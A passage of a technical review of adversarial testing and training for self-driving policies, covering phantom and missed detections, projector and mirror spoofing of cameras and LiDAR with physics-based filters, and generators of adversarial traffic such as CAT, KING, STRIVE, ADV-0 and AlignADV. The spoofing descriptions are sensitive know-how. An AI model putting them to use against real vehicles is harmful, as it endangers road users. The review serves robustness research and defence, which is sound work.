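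Sadeghi, Lord and colleagues (2023), in *Attacking Motion Planners Using Adversarial Perception Errors*, ran a similar search on two planners that use hand-written rules or optimisation instead of learning. They searched for harmful combinations of missed vehicles and small shifts in position or heading, but did not include phantoms, and they too used the errors only for testing. They first adjusted the system's settings until 100 random samples of typical errors caused no collision in any scenario, but the search still found errors that led to crashes. In one left turn, a single missed detection among 390, combined with small shifts, caused a crash. Most of the error sequences that led to crashes scored better on standard measures of detection quality than 99% of the detector's real output.

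The planners' robustness to random errors thus did not protect them against carefully chosen ones, and the same may well be true of a policy trained on random phantoms. Adding worst-case errors to the training data might not help much, because Sadeghi and colleagues found that small random changes to a harmful sequence usually made it harmless. If failures are that isolated, training on one may do little to prevent others, and the search for harmful sequences would have to continue throughout training.

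*Injecting Hallucinations in Autonomous Vehicles* (Nascimento, Shimanuki and colleagues, 2026) gives some idea of which phantoms matter most. The team ran 18,356 simulations of a car crossing a junction without traffic lights, where five other vehicles had right of way. A rule-based controller chose a gap in the traffic, and the team inserted six kinds of perception error between the detector and the controller. They again used the errors only to test the controller, not to train it.

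Phantoms multiplied the odds of a collision by 2.23, from a baseline of about 1%. Missed vehicles multiplied them by 5.20, which supports the usual practice of tuning detectors to miss as little as possible. Besides wasting time, a phantom presumably makes the controller aim for a different gap, which can bring the car into the path of a real vehicle.

Across all six kinds of error, those that lasted a whole run multiplied the odds by 3.86 and intermittent ones by 2.34. A 5% chance of an error made no measurable difference, while a 50% chance multiplied the odds by 8.53. Long-lived phantoms may therefore deserve more attention in training than phantoms that last two or three frames, as Bühler's test phantoms did. Nascimento and colleagues also report that errors reduced the closest distance to another vehicle by 1.60 metres, but this result is hard to interpret. The reduction was almost as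 large when errors had a 1% chance of occurring (1.62 metres) as when they had a 50% chance (1.77 metres), even though many of the runs at 1% can't have contained any error. Some other difference between the baseline runs and the rest may be responsible.

### Removing phantoms before they reach the planner

A car can also filter out phantoms before they reach the planner. The confidence threshold in Bühler's experiment is the simplest example. More elaborate filters check for the physical signs of one kind of phantom.

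Camera systems can mistake a projected or displayed picture for a real object. In one demonstration on a closed road, a Tesla Model X slowed from 18 to 14 miles per hour for a projected image of a pedestrian, even though the car also had radar. Object detectors learn the shapes, edges and colours of real objects, and their training data contains no projections labelled "phantom", so they classify a picture with the right outline as a real object.

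One remedy is a committee-of-experts classifier, a group of small models that each examine a different property of the detected object: the light it reflects, its surface, its apparent depth or whether it fits the surrounding scene. A single large network might rely on one of these properties and fail whenever it was missing. At a threshold that produced no false positives, the committee had a true-positive rate of 99.4%. When it was added to seven road-sign detectors, it cut the rate at which projected signs fooled them from between 81.2% and 99.7% to 0.01%. These figures measure image classification, not how a car would drive with the classifier installed.

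The newest filter is for LiDAR. A mirror beside the road can redirect the sensor's laser pulses towards another object, so the sensor records a copy of that object where nothing stands. Defences that look for forged signals miss the copy because the pulses are genuine. *MirrorGuard* (Bouferroum, Alla and colleagues, 2026) describes a filter that uses the physics of reflection instead. Every false return must come from a direction that passes through the mirror's outline. The mirror is opaque, so no direct return can come from behind it. The copy is also darker than its surroundings, because each pulse reflects off the mirror twice. The filter uses no machine learning; it checks these conditions over several scans and deletes the returns that meet them before any detector receives the data.

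On nine recordings of a real car passing a real mirror, the filter removed 96.3% of the phantom's returns, and 98.3% of the returns it removed were phantom. It wrongly deleted 483 of 22.9 million other returns. The team also connected the filter to Autoware, an open-source driving system, in the CARLA simulator. The car stopped for the phantom in all ten runs at each of two mirror angles without the filter, and never stopped with it. In a further test, a second car following behind hit the first in all five runs without the filter and in none of the five with it. The stops in the main test had lasted less than two seconds, and the simulated following driver reacted after 1.75 seconds. Jin and colleagues feared this kind of rear-end crash, which the Tesla investigation never documented and which occurred here only in simulation.

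Bouferroum and colleagues also tested five published machine-learning models as filters. Trained on seven of the real recordings, with an eighth used to set the threshold, and tested on the ninth, the best model found 98.4% of the phantom returns at 97.2% precision, about as good as the physics-based filter. When the test used a mirror angle outside the range of the training data, the share it found fell to 50%. After training on simulated phantoms alone, all five models found at least 96.6% of the phantom returns in new simulated drives, but on the real recordings they deleted far more genuine returns than false ones. A policy trained and tested only on invented phantoms could likewise do well in testing and badly on real ones, although these models work on individual laser returns, and a policy that works on object lists may transfer better.

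The physics-based filter covers only flat, stationary mirrors, and the team has yet to test it properly on glass facades and wet roads, which cause reflections in everyday driving. It also takes time to confirm a phantom. Most of each scan reached Autoware after 0.13 seconds, but returns from suspicious directions took 0.73 seconds. If the suspicious object is real, a car at 20 kilometres per hour travels about 4 metres in those 0.73 seconds, which leaves it less room to brake.

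A filter's main advantage over phantom training is that it need not affect ordinary driving. In 27 simulated drives without an attack, the mirror filter removed no returns, whereas phantom training lowered the score of Jin's network by a fifth on clean scenes. The main disadvantage is that each filter handles only one cause, so the mirror filter does not help with a projected pedestrian, nor the committee of experts with a mirror. A policy trained on phantoms in its object list could in principle handle either, because it does not depend on how the false object arose. Jin and colleagues left a comparison with explicit phantom detection to future work, and none of these studies tested a phantom-trained policy behind a physical filter.

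## Generating adversarial vehicles against the policy in training

Bühler's and Jin's phantoms came from the same random distributions throughout training. An adversarial vehicle can change as the policy improves. Once the policy has learned to brake for a cut-in from the left, the attacker can instead merge normally and then brake hard. Training becomes a two-player game, and researchers have borrowed the mathematics for it from game theory and control engineering.

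### The min-max objective

Let J(π, f) be the total reward that the driving policy π can expect when the other road users behave according to f. Ordinary reinforcement learning holds f fixed, for example at log replay, and searches for the policy with the highest J. Min-max training solves a harder problem:

max over π of [ min over f in F of J(π, f) ].

The inner minimum finds the worst traffic for a given policy, and the outer maximum picks the policy whose worst case is best. F is the set of behaviours available to the adversary.

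Suppose a fast policy scores 100 points in calm traffic and 10 when another car cuts in, while a careful policy scores 80 and 60. If cut-ins happen in 1% of runs, the fast policy averages 99.1 points and the careful one 79.8, so ordinary training selects the fast policy. Min-max training selects the careful one because its worst score is 60 rather than 10. It would do the same if cut-ins happened once in a million runs, because the objective depends on which behaviours F includes, not on how often they occur.

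In *Robust Adversarial Reinforcement Learning*, Pinto, Davidson and colleagues (2017) developed the form of adversarial training that driving researchers later adopted. They trained simulated robots to walk, hop or swim, and wanted the policies to still work if friction or weight differed from the simulator's settings. They treated any such difference as an extra force on the robot and trained a second policy, the adversary, to push the robot where a push would do the most harm. At each step, the robot's policy receives a reward r and the adversary receives −r.

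Solving this game exactly takes time that grows exponentially with the number of possible actions, so the team alternated between training the robot's policy with the adversary frozen and training the adversary with the robot's policy frozen. Averaged over 50 training runs per task, the reward on four tasks was higher than after ordinary training, even in tests without an adversary.

Pinto and colleagues also warned that the method can fail in two ways. A policy trained against a fixed adversary can learn to counter that adversary's behaviour and little else. An adversary with too much force can always knock the robot over, so the robot's policy never practises its task.

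### Why the attacker must drive plausibly

An attacker without limits could cross the central barrier at any speed. Every policy would then have the same worst case, a crash, so the outer maximum could not be used to choose between them. Milder but still unrealistic attacks make the policy needlessly cautious. If cars in training regularly jump a full lane sideways in half a second, the policy learns to keep far away from every car beside it.

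*CAT* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2023) therefore restricts F to behaviour in line with realistic traffic, since a policy trained on anything else would not be applicable in practice. Realistic attacks can still be unavoidable, as when a driver runs a red light and nobody else has room to stop, so ensuring that a scenario is solvable requires a separate check.

### Scripted and precomputed attacks

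The easiest way to generate an attacker is with a script, like the one Zhang and colleagues wrote as a baseline for their own method. In each recorded scene, the script picks the road user that the dataset marks as relevant to the ego vehicle. It then draws a smooth curve through a mix of points from the ego vehicle's planned route and the other road user's recorded path. This puts the attacker in the ego vehicle's way, but the script doesn't check whether a human driver would take that path. Policies trained on these attacks became over-cautious and covered less of their routes.

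A better generator can also run just once, before training starts. It searches for a path that would hit the ego vehicle on its recorded route, and training can then reuse the altered scene any number of times. Even a slow generator is practical this way, since 400 scenes at two and a half minutes each take about 17 hours.

The weakness is that the attack targets a person's recorded drive, and the policy may drive differently. If the policy sets off two seconds later or drives a little slower, it may never meet the attacker. Once it has learned to avoid the attack, it faces no new ones. Zhang and colleagues found that policies trained this way crashed more often than policies that met new attacks throughout training.

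### Searching with gradients

*KING* (Hanselmann, Renz and colleagues, 2022) searches for attacks by following a gradient, as in neural network training. It starts from ordinary traffic in CARLA and adjusts each attacking car's steering and acceleration at every time step. A 20-second scene has 80 steps, so four attackers have 640 adjustable numbers in total. The program runs the scene with the policy driving the ego vehicle, computes a loss, changes the numbers to lower it, and runs the scene again.

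The cost has three parts. The first is the average distance between the ego vehicle and the nearest attacker, so lowering the cost brings them closer together. The second penalises attackers for coming too close to each other, and the third for approaching the edge of the road.

To follow a gradient, the program must calculate how a small change in steering now will move the attacker later. It does this with a kinematic bicycle model, a simple formula that treats a car as one front wheel and one rear wheel. The change also affects what the ego vehicle perceives, and therefore how it drives, but KING leaves this effect out of the gradient. Leaving it out shortens each round from 3.27 seconds to 1.90. With three minutes of computing per scene, KING found a collision in 82.5% of scenes, compared with 75.8% for the full gradient. KING can also attack policies that take camera images, because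 the program doesn't have to differentiate through the image renderer.

Gradients helped less than the headline figure suggests. Random search given the same three minutes found a collision in 66.7% of scenes, and the best method without gradients reached 68.3%. Many scenes evidently contain a crash that is easy to find with enough attempts.

KING relies only on the bicycle model and the two penalties to keep traffic plausible, and a car can satisfy all three and still behave very oddly. In one published example, the attacker stops inside a junction. Hanselmann and colleagues accept that many of their scenes would seldom occur in daily traffic, but argue that they are looking for rare events.

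*Generating Useful Accident-Prone Driving Scenarios via a Learned Traffic Prior* (Rempe, Philion et al., 2021) presents STRIVE, a method that aims for more realistic scenarios. It uses a neural network trained on real traffic, which can turn a short list of numbers into a vehicle's future path and estimate how likely that list is in a given scene. STRIVE searches over these lists instead of steering commands. It adjusts every vehicle in the scene at once and penalizes unlikely lists, so the cars around the attacker also behave sensibly.

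STRIVE may not be able to differentiate the planner it attacks, so its traffic model contains a stand-in for the planner. In each round, STRIVE runs the real planner, pulls the stand-in's path towards the real planner's path, and computes the gradient through the stand-in. After finding a collision, STRIVE runs a second search for a path that would have avoided the collision.

Because the training data contained no collisions, a strong likelihood penalty made it difficult for any car to hit the planner. Rempe and colleagues solved this by relaxing the penalty for whichever car is closest to a collision. If two cars are 2 and 5 metres from the planner's predicted position at a single moment, their formula gives the nearer car an attack weight of 0.95 and multiplies its penalty by 0.05. The farther car gets an attack weight of 0.05, and its penalty is multiplied by 0.95. The attacker therefore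 has the most freedom to behave strangely, even though its plausibility matters most. A bicycle model still rules out physically impossible movements, but it can't stop a car from deliberately steering at the ego vehicle.

### A second policy as the attacker

The adversary can also be a learned policy, as in the original robot experiments. Once trained, it needs no search and reacts to the ego vehicle at every step instead of following a fixed path. Kuutti, Fallah and Bowden (2021), in *ARC*, tried this on motorway car-following. The ego vehicle controls only its accelerator and brake, and the adversary drives the car in front. The adversary's reward is 1 divided by the gap in seconds, capped at 100, so a 2-second gap earns 0.5 and a 0.1-second gap earns 10.

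Here F limits the lead car to speeds between 12 and 30 metres per second and to braking at no more than 6 metres per second squared. The team chose these limits so that a good follower could avoid every crash. The ego policy has no separate reward, and training adjusts it to increase the same loss that the adversary is meant to reduce.

Training against a fixed adversary can leave a policy far more vulnerable to new ones. Kuutti and colleagues took a policy that had learned by imitation, trained it further against one or more adversaries, and then tested it by training new adversaries against it for 2,500 episodes each. The original policy crashed 800 times on average. After further training against a single frozen adversary, with a penalty for departing from its original driving style, it crashed 2,490 times, or in nearly every episode. Without that penalty, it never crashed, but it kept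 an average gap of 21 seconds to the car in front.

When the single adversary kept learning, crashes fell to 1,150, still more than with no adversarial training. The policy crashed only 78 times after training against 25 adversaries that learned in parallel, each free to find its own strategy. With 50 adversaries, crashes rose to 320, perhaps because the team kept the total at 2,500 training episodes, which left only 50 for each adversary. One adversary was not enough even in car-following, a narrow test in which the lead car can do little except speed up and brake.

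Srinivasan, Paras and Bera (2025), in *Adversarial Agent Behavior Learning in Autonomous Driving Using Deep Reinforcement Learning*, went through the alternation only once, in a simple motorway simulator:

1. They trained an ego policy among rule-following cars with PPO, a common reinforcement-learning algorithm that limits how far each update can change the policy.
2. They trained an adversary against that policy with TD3, an algorithm that learns from stored past experience.
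3. They trained a new ego policy with PPO among the adversaries from the second step.

The adversary earns 1 point if only the ego vehicle crashes, 0.5 if both crash, −1 if only the adversary crashes, and 0 otherwise. This reward makes ramming attractive. An adversary that can ram the ego vehicle with certainty earns 0.5, because both vehicles crash. A subtler maneuver that makes only the ego vehicle crash with probability p, and only the adversary crash otherwise, earns p − (1 − p) = 2p − 1 on average, which is better than ramming only if p is above 0.75. The reward doesn't include a term for plausible driving. Over 100 runs among adversaries, the new ego policy earned more reward and lasted longer than the first one, but it had already trained against the same kind of adversary in step three.

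Sharif and Marijan (2021), in *Adversarial Deep Reinforcement Learning for Improving the Robustness of Multi-agent Autonomous Driving*, used a similar two-step scheme with policies that drive from camera images. They trained the adversary against frozen policies and then retrained those policies with the adversary still in the scene. They give the example of an adversarial car that learns to mostly steer off the road while crossing a junction. Such a car disrupts the policy, even though it may never threaten the ego vehicle, because nothing in the training images looked like it.

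A newer kind of generator draws on a vision-language model's general knowledge of traffic. In *VILTA*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2026) use Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash to edit the path of a nearby car during training. A table of rules first sets the manoeuvre, so that a car ahead in the same lane brakes suddenly, for instance, and one in the next lane cuts in. A simple program draws a normal path for that car, and the model alters it. Other programs then smooth the altered path and steer a simulated car along it, which removes movements a real car couldn't make.

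Chen and colleagues compared 100 cases and found that the edited paths came closer to the ego vehicle than the normal ones. Paths the model wrote from scratch were as varied as the edited ones but came no closer than normal traffic. The model apparently had to start from an ordinary path to produce a dangerous one.

### How CAT chooses an attack

CAT, short for closed-loop adversarial training, replaces the search with a choice from a short list. A motion predictor trained on real traffic proposes the paths that a car might plausibly take, and CAT picks the one that best combines plausibility with danger. By Bayes' rule, the probability of an attacker's path and an ego run, given that they end in a collision, is proportional to the product of three terms:

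P(attacker's path | scene) × P(ego run | attacker's path, scene) × P(collision | both).

The motion predictor supplies the first term. The second describes how the policy would drive, and the third is a matter of geometry.

The scenes come from the Waymo Open Motion Dataset and run in MetaDrive. Each lasts nine seconds. The first second stays as recorded, and CAT rewrites the next eight for a single attacking car. One round of training goes as follows:

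1. Draw a recorded scene at random.
2. Look up the policy's last five runs through this scene. Each has a weight Pⱼ, which is the probability of the policy choosing that run's sequence of actions.
3. Give the first second to the motion predictor, a network called DenseTNT. It returns 32 candidate paths for the attacker, each with a probability Pᵢ.
4. Compare all 160 pairs of candidate path and ego run, and check at each time step whether the outlines of the two cars overlap. If they first overlap at step k, the collision likelihood is 0.99ᵏ. If they never do, it is zero.
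5. For each candidate, multiply each run's weight by its collision likelihood, add up the five results, and multiply the sum by the candidate's own probability Pᵢ.
6. Select the candidate with the highest score and reset the simulator so that the attacker follows this path.
7. Let the policy drive, add the new run to the stored ones, update the policy, and go back to the first step.

The factor 0.99ᵏ discounts later collisions because motion predictions become less reliable further into the future. A collision at step 20 is weighted by 0.82 and one at step 80 by 0.45.

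An example with three candidates and two stored runs shows how the score works. Run one has a weight of 0.7, and run two has a weight of 0.3.

| Candidate | Probability | Hits run one | Hits run two | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.6 | Never | Never | 0 |
| B | 0.3 | Step 40 (0.669) | Never | 0.3 × 0.7 × 0.669 = 0.140 |
| C | 0.1 | Step 20 (0.818) | Step 25 (0.778) | 0.1 × (0.7 × 0.818 + 0.3 × 0.778) = 0.081 |

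Candidate A is the most natural path, but it is harmless. Candidate C hits both runs early, but CAT selects B because a real driver is three times as likely to take B as C. CAT would select C only if C's probability were above about 0.17.

If the policy then learns to avoid B, B's score drops to zero once the stored runs reflect the change, and C becomes the attack if it still hits one of those runs. The attacks therefore adapt to the policy, but with a delay. Zhang and colleagues trained on 400 scenes, so each scene comes up about once in 400 episodes, and the oldest of its five stored runs is about 2,000 episodes old. Early in training, when the policy changes quickly, CAT may be generating attacks against behavior the policy has already abandoned.

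Zhang and colleagues compared generators on 100 test scenes, using three ways of driving the ego vehicle: repeating its recorded path, following a rule-based controller, and using a policy already trained on Waymo scenes. M2I in the table is a motion predictor they adapted for attacks. It predicts the ego vehicle's reaction from ordinary human traffic instead of from the policy's own runs.

| Generator | Crashes, recorded path | Crashes, rule-based controller | Crashes, trained policy | Seconds per scene |
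|---|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | 0% | 34% | 14% | – |
| M2I | 47% | 41% | 19% | 0.41 |
| STRIVE | 85% | 82% | 66% | 153.10 |
| CAT, one stored run | 91% | 71% | 62% | 0.66 |
| CAT, five stored runs | 91% | 86% | 69% | 3.34 |

CAT with five runs is about as effective as STRIVE, since 69% and 66% differ by only three scenes, and it is 46 times as fast. Speed determines whether generating new attacks during training is practical. For 10,000 episodes, CAT needs about nine hours and STRIVE would need almost 18 days.

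M2I's attacks raised the trained policy's crash rate by only five percentage points, which shows how much an attacker gains from knowing how this particular policy drives. Attacks didn't cause every crash in the table. The rule-based controller crashed in a third of the scenes with no attack (first row), probably in part because cars in log replay don't react to the ego vehicle.

CAT's success rate falls from 91% against a car that repeats its recorded path to 69% against a trained policy. One likely reason is that CAT uses stored runs for the second term of the product. That term should describe how the policy would drive in response to each candidate path, but in the stored runs the policy was responding to earlier traffic. A path that cuts across a stored run may miss the car if the policy brakes in response to the attacker.

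CAT also approximates the attacker's goal. Zhang and colleagues prove that choosing the most likely collision is equivalent to minimising the policy's reward, but they assume the reward consists only of progress and a collision penalty. The simulator's default reward also deducts 10 points for leaving the road, but only 1 for hitting a car. The surest way to lower that reward would be to crowd the ego vehicle off the road, and CAT never searches for such an attack.

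### ADV-0: attacking the whole reward

*Preference-Guided Adversarial Policy Optimization for Long-Tail Robust Driving* (2026) makes a similar criticism. If the policy trains for safety, progress and comfort while the attacker looks only for collisions, the policy can learn to avoid one kind of crash and stay weak everywhere else. The paper's method, ADV-0, gives the attacker the exact opposite of the policy's goal, so the attacker tries to lower the policy's total reward, or return, in any way it can.

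Plausibility enters as a cost. The attacker gains when the policy's expected return J falls, and it pays when its choice of paths moves away from ordinary traffic. The temperature τ sets the price of moving away. The best compromise has an exact solution, in which the attacker should choose path Y with probability

P*(Y) = P_prior(Y) × exp(−J(Y)/τ) / Z.

P_prior is the probability of the path in ordinary traffic, and Z makes the probabilities add up to one. Like CAT, ADV-0 multiplies plausibility by harm. But CAT always picks the path with the highest score, while ADV-0 draws a path at random, giving more harmful paths a higher probability.

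Running the simulator to find J for every candidate would take too long, so ADV-0 estimates it. It stores the policy's recent runs, as CAT does, and uses simple geometry to estimate the reward the policy would have earned on those runs if the attacker had followed the new path. For a scene the policy has not yet driven, ADV-0 first runs the policy once against the recorded traffic. The generator already proposes plausible paths more often than implausible ones, so ADV-0 picks among the candidates with probability proportional to exp(−J/τ) alone.

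Suppose the generator proposes three paths, and the policy's estimated returns against them are 0.2, 0.3 and 0.6 on an illustrative scale. The temperature determines how often ADV-0 selects each path.

| Temperature | Return 0.2 | Return 0.3 | Return 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Close to 0 | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| 0.1 | 72% | 27% | 1% |
| 5.0 | 34% | 34% | 32% |

At a temperature near zero, the policy meets the harshest candidate every time, while at 5.0 the choice is close to random. ADV-0 trained policies at different temperatures and found that both extremes gave worse results than 0.1. Its explanation is that the harshest attacker overwhelms the policy early in training, while the mildest seldom exposes a weakness.

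Temperatures near zero come closest to the inner minimum of the min-max objective, but they produced a worse policy than a softer version of the objective did. This fits the warning about overpowered adversaries from the robot experiments and ARC's finding that a policy needs a variety of opponents. The value 0.1 depends on the scale of the rewards. If an engineer multiplied all the rewards by ten, the matching temperature would be 1.

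### Teaching the generator from pairs

Choosing among candidate paths works only if the generator produces a dangerous one. As the policy improves, the paths that still make it fail become rarer in ordinary traffic, and a fixed generator may stop producing them. ADV-0 therefore trains the generator too, using a technique that other researchers developed to adjust language models to human preferences.

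The program takes two candidate paths for the same scene and marks the one with the lower estimated return as preferred. It keeps the pair only if the paths lie far enough apart and their returns differ by at least a set margin, since a tiny difference in return might be an error in the estimate. With a margin of 0.2, the example above yields two pairs, in which the paths with returns of 0.2 and 0.3 are each preferred to the one with 0.6. The program discards the pair with returns of 0.2 and 0.3.

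Let G(Y) be the probability that the generator gives a path and G_ref(Y) the probability from a frozen copy of the original. For a preferred path w and a rejected path l, training minimises

−log σ( τ × [ log(G(w)/G_ref(w)) − log(G(l)/G_ref(l)) ] ),

where σ is the function that turns any number into a probability between 0 and 1. At the start, the generator equals its frozen copy, the bracket is zero, and σ gives 0.5. Training lowers the loss by making w more likely, relative to the frozen copy, and l less likely. The labels stay current because the program recomputes them from the policy's latest runs.

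The exact solution multiplies the probability of a path with a return of 0.2, relative to that of a path with a return of 0.6, by exp((0.6 − 0.2)/0.1), or about 55. If the first path was a tenth as likely as the second in ordinary traffic, it becomes about five times as likely. The trained generator may not reach these proportions, because each label records only which path was worse for the policy, not by how much.

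All of this depends on the geometric estimate of J, which, like CAT's stored runs, doesn't account for how the policy would react. ADV-0 checked the estimate against 12,800 full simulations. The estimate ranked two paths in the right order 80% of the time, and its top four included the path that was actually worst for the policy in 84% of cases. The policy's average return was 29.9 under the attacks the estimate selected, compared with 27.6 under those that full simulation would have selected. The estimate therefore selects slightly weaker attacks, which may not hurt training, given that the harshest setting trained worse.

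Some of the resulting attacks disrupt the ego vehicle without a crash, for example by making it stall at a junction or stray from its route. The generator's paths were less likely in ordinary traffic than CAT's, as the team intended, but scored about the same on a measure of realism. Policies trained with ADV-0 also crashed less than CAT-trained ones against attackers that neither had faced in training.

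An attacker that targets the whole reward inherits the reward's mistakes. If the designer sets the penalty for harsh braking too high relative to the penalty for a crash, the attacker will focus mainly on making the ego vehicle brake, and the policy will get too little practice at avoiding crashes.

The same paper compares the generators against a policy trained by reinforcement learning. That policy crashed in 17% of scenes with no attack, 21% under KING, 37% under CAT and 41% under ADV-0. The rates for KING and CAT are far below the 82.5% and 69% reported in their original papers. KING's original tests used different scenes, a different policy and up to four attackers. CAT's original tests used the same simulator and the same source of recordings, and its success rate is nearly the same in both papers (91% and 90%) when the ego vehicle repeats its recorded path. The difference therefore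 probably comes from the policies or from how each team ran the attack, and a generator's success rate is hard to interpret without knowing which policy it was tested against.

A scripted attacker caused more crashes than any of them, in 70% of scenes. It also lowered the policy's average return the most, from 51.7 with no attack to 24.9, while ADV-0 lowered it to 39.1. Requiring a generator to stay close to real traffic removes much of its ability to cause crashes, so a high crash count alone is a poor reason to choose one for training.

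## Keeping hazards survivable and mixing them with ordinary driving

A generator can cause many crashes by producing scenes that no driver could survive. Those scenes add nothing to training and may make the policy timid. Survivable attacks can also do harm if they replace too much of the ordinary driving in training, so a trainer has to decide which attacks to allow and how often to use them.

### Why an unavoidable crash teaches nothing

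Reinforcement learning improves a policy by comparing actions. In one common form, training moves the policy's parameters θ in the direction

E[ ∇θ log π(a | s) × A(s, a) ],

where A(s, a), the advantage, is the total reward expected after action a in situation s, minus the average over the actions the policy might take there. Actions with a positive advantage become more likely.

Suppose the policy is equally likely to brake, swerve or accelerate, and a collision gives a reward of −10. If only braking avoids the collision, the three actions earn 0, −10 and −10, and the average is −6.7. Braking has an advantage of 6.7 and the other two have −3.3 each, so training shifts the policy towards braking. If all three actions end in a collision, each earns −10, which is also the average, so every advantage is zero and the gradient doesn't shift the policy towards any of them.

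Unavoidable crashes can teach a policy to be timid, because many are unavoidable only once the ego vehicle has moved off, and the policy can prevent those by staying put. Suppose crossing a junction earns 10 points, a crash loses 30, and in a fraction u of scenes a car appears that the ego vehicle can't escape after it has set off. Crossing is then worth 10(1 − u) − 30u = 10 − 40u on average, and waiting is worth 0. Once u exceeds a quarter, the best policy is never to cross. If the ego vehicle could escape by braking halfway across, the policy could learn to cross and brake when necessary.

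*From Attacks to Curricula* (Mei, Nie and colleagues, 2026) argues that unsolvable scenes have this effect on driving policies and can even make training collapse. It cites as evidence a 2026 *Nature Communications* article by Feng and colleagues, from a project led by the University of Michigan. The university's own account of the project, *Self-driving cars* (University of Michigan Engineering, 2026), instead reports that training on near misses together with crashes improved a vehicle's safety performance by 90% in tests at the university's track. It mentions neither unavoidable crashes nor over-cautious driving. Henry Liu, who directs the test facility, explains that a near miss is a dangerous situation the vehicle got through, and that near misses are a thousand times as common as crashes in simulated testing. That is a good argument for training on survivable hazards, but it isn't evidence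 that training on unsurvivable hazards does harm.

Mei's experiment shows little sign of harm from unsolvable scenes. Policies trained with CAT, which doesn't check whether the policy can escape, completed 75.7% of their routes in ordinary test scenes, compared with 73.7% after training on log replay alone. This may be because few of CAT's attacks were unsolvable, since only about 4% of its candidate paths failed Mei's solvability test. The argument about gradients is sound, but its importance depends on how many unsolvable scenes a generator produces.

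### A natural-looking path with no way out

Mei and colleagues call a scene φ solvable if

max over π in Π of J(π, φ) ≥ δ.

Here J is the total reward, Π is the set of all possible driving policies, and δ is a minimum level of safety. Unlike plain min-max training, the generator searches only scenes that meet this condition, looking for those in which the current policy earns the least reward.

Plausibility is how likely a real driver is to take the attacker's path. Solvability depends on that path, but just as much on where the ego vehicle is, how fast it is going and how much room it has. Suppose a driver makes an ordinary mistake, pulling out of a side street and stopping across the lane while the ego vehicle approaches at 15 metres per second. With full braking at 8 metres per second squared, the ego vehicle needs 14 metres to stop. If the car pulls out 20 metres ahead, braking is enough.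 If the driver makes the same mistake 10 metres ahead, the ego vehicle would hit the car at about 8 metres per second even with full braking, so it has to swerve, and with oncoming traffic in the next lane it cannot avoid a collision.

CAT and ADV-0 both favour plausible paths, and neither tests for an escape. ADV-0's temperature setting only makes the harshest attacks less frequent.

Another approach is to change the attacker's reward. In *Dynamically Expanding Capacity of Autonomous Driving with Near-Miss Focused Training Framework*, Yang, Li and colleagues (2024) reward the surrounding vehicles, which act as the attackers, for producing near misses. Their reward still has a gradient in scenes that end in a collision, so the attackers can learn from those scenes too. They train the attackers and the ego policy together, using Pinto's adversarial method. Rewarding near misses tends to discourage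 attackers from leaving the ego vehicle without an escape, but it doesn't guarantee that an escape exists.

### Teaching the generator to leave an escape

Mei and colleagues' method, AlignADV, builds on CAT. It uses the same simulator, the same source of recorded scenes and the same motion predictor, which proposes 32 paths for the attacking car. Before the driving policy starts training, AlignADV retrains the motion predictor:

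1. It puts each candidate path into the scene and lets a rule-based expert drive the ego vehicle.
2. It labels the path solvable if the expert has no collision and completes at least 85% of the route.
3. It pairs a random solvable path with a random unsolvable one from the same scene and marks the solvable one as preferred.
4. It trains the motion predictor on these pairs with the same kind of loss that ADV-0 uses.

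Because of the 85% requirement, standing still does not count as a solution. AlignADV skips scenes in which all 32 paths are solvable. When no path is solvable, it prefers paths that let the expert get further before crashing.

ADV-0 uses preference pairs to make attacks more harmful, while AlignADV uses them to make attacks escapable. The danger comes from the next step, when AlignADV uses CAT's score to choose among the candidate attacks.

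Retraining cut the number of unsolvable paths from 606 to 20 and raised the solvable share from 96.05% to 99.87%. The attacks stayed about as close, with the average minimum time to collision (how soon two vehicles would collide if they kept their current motion) going from 0.582 to 0.577 seconds. The candidate paths also stayed about as varied, with the average distance between them going from 2.77 to 2.71 metres.

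These totals match 32 candidates for each of the study's 480 scenes, so they cover every candidate the generator proposed. CAT's scoring selects the candidates most likely to hit the ego vehicle, and those are presumably unsolvable more often than the rest. More than 4% of the attacks the original generator supplied in training may therefore have been unsolvable.

### What one expert can and cannot establish

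The solvable label depends heavily on the expert, which has access to the exact future positions of all other vehicles. The expert brakes when it predicts a collision from the front or side, and accelerates when a car is about to hit it from behind and the road ahead is clear. It steers only to follow the lane, so it never swerves.

An escape may exist even when the expert fails to find one. The car that stops across the lane 10 metres ahead is avoidable if the next lane is free, but an expert that can only brake may hit it, and AlignADV would then label the path unsolvable. Retraining makes such paths rarer, so the policy gets less practice in situations where it needs to swerve. The 85% requirement can cause a similar error because each scene lasts only nine seconds. If the right response is to stop and let the other car clear the junction, the expert may run out of time to meet the requirement.

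The label can also mark a path as solvable when the policy could not survive it. Because the expert has access to the future, it can start braking while the other car is still waiting in the side street. A policy that can't react until the car moves could not avoid the crash. This is the imitation gap again, in the labels instead of the demonstrations. A fairer test would give the expert only what the policy can observe and would let it swerve.

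STRIVE's second search looks for a path that would have avoided the collision, and it doesn't depend on one driver's habits. But STRIVE is slow, and a failed search doesn't prove that the collision was unavoidable. Mei and colleagues suggest replacing their single expert with several more advanced ones.

### Choosing scenes by predicted failure

AlignADV also predicts whether the current policy will succeed in each scene, so that training can concentrate on scenes where the policy is likely to fail. Because running every scene in the simulator would take too long, a neural network estimates the probability of success, p, from two kinds of information.

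The first kind is what Mei and colleagues call a behavioural fingerprint. They selected 149 traffic situations, some typical and some close to a collision, and recorded the steering and acceleration the policy would choose in each, which gives 298 numbers that change as the policy learns. The second kind concerns the scene itself. AlignADV takes 20 moments from an earlier run, computes what the current policy would do at each, and adds estimates of the reward that would follow. Some of these estimates come from the policy's own training and some from two policies trained beforehand.

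The network was right in 72.9% of cases. In the tenth of cases where it predicted failure most confidently, the policy failed 88.5% of the time. A simple rule based on the lowest reward estimate reached 65.4% and 79.6% on these measures. Removing the fingerprint lowered the network's results only slightly, to 72.8% and 87.4%.

Each scene then gets a weight of 1 − p, where p is its predicted success rate. Three scenes with p values of 0.9, 0.5 and 0.2 have weights of 0.1, 0.5 and 0.8, so they are sampled 7%, 36% and 57% of the time. AlignADV updates the weights every 25,000 simulation steps.

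A weakness of this rule is that it gives unsolvable scenes the highest weight. Suppose 4% of the stored scenes are unsolvable and the policy succeeds in 80% of the rest. With accurate predictions, the unsolvable scenes make up 17% of the draws. If the policy improves to 90%, they make up 29%. If only 0.13% of the scenes are unsolvable, the rate Mei and colleagues report after retraining, they make up less than 1% of the draws at the 80% success rate. The sampler therefore needs a generator that leaves the policy a way to escape.

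### What the generator and the sampler each contributed

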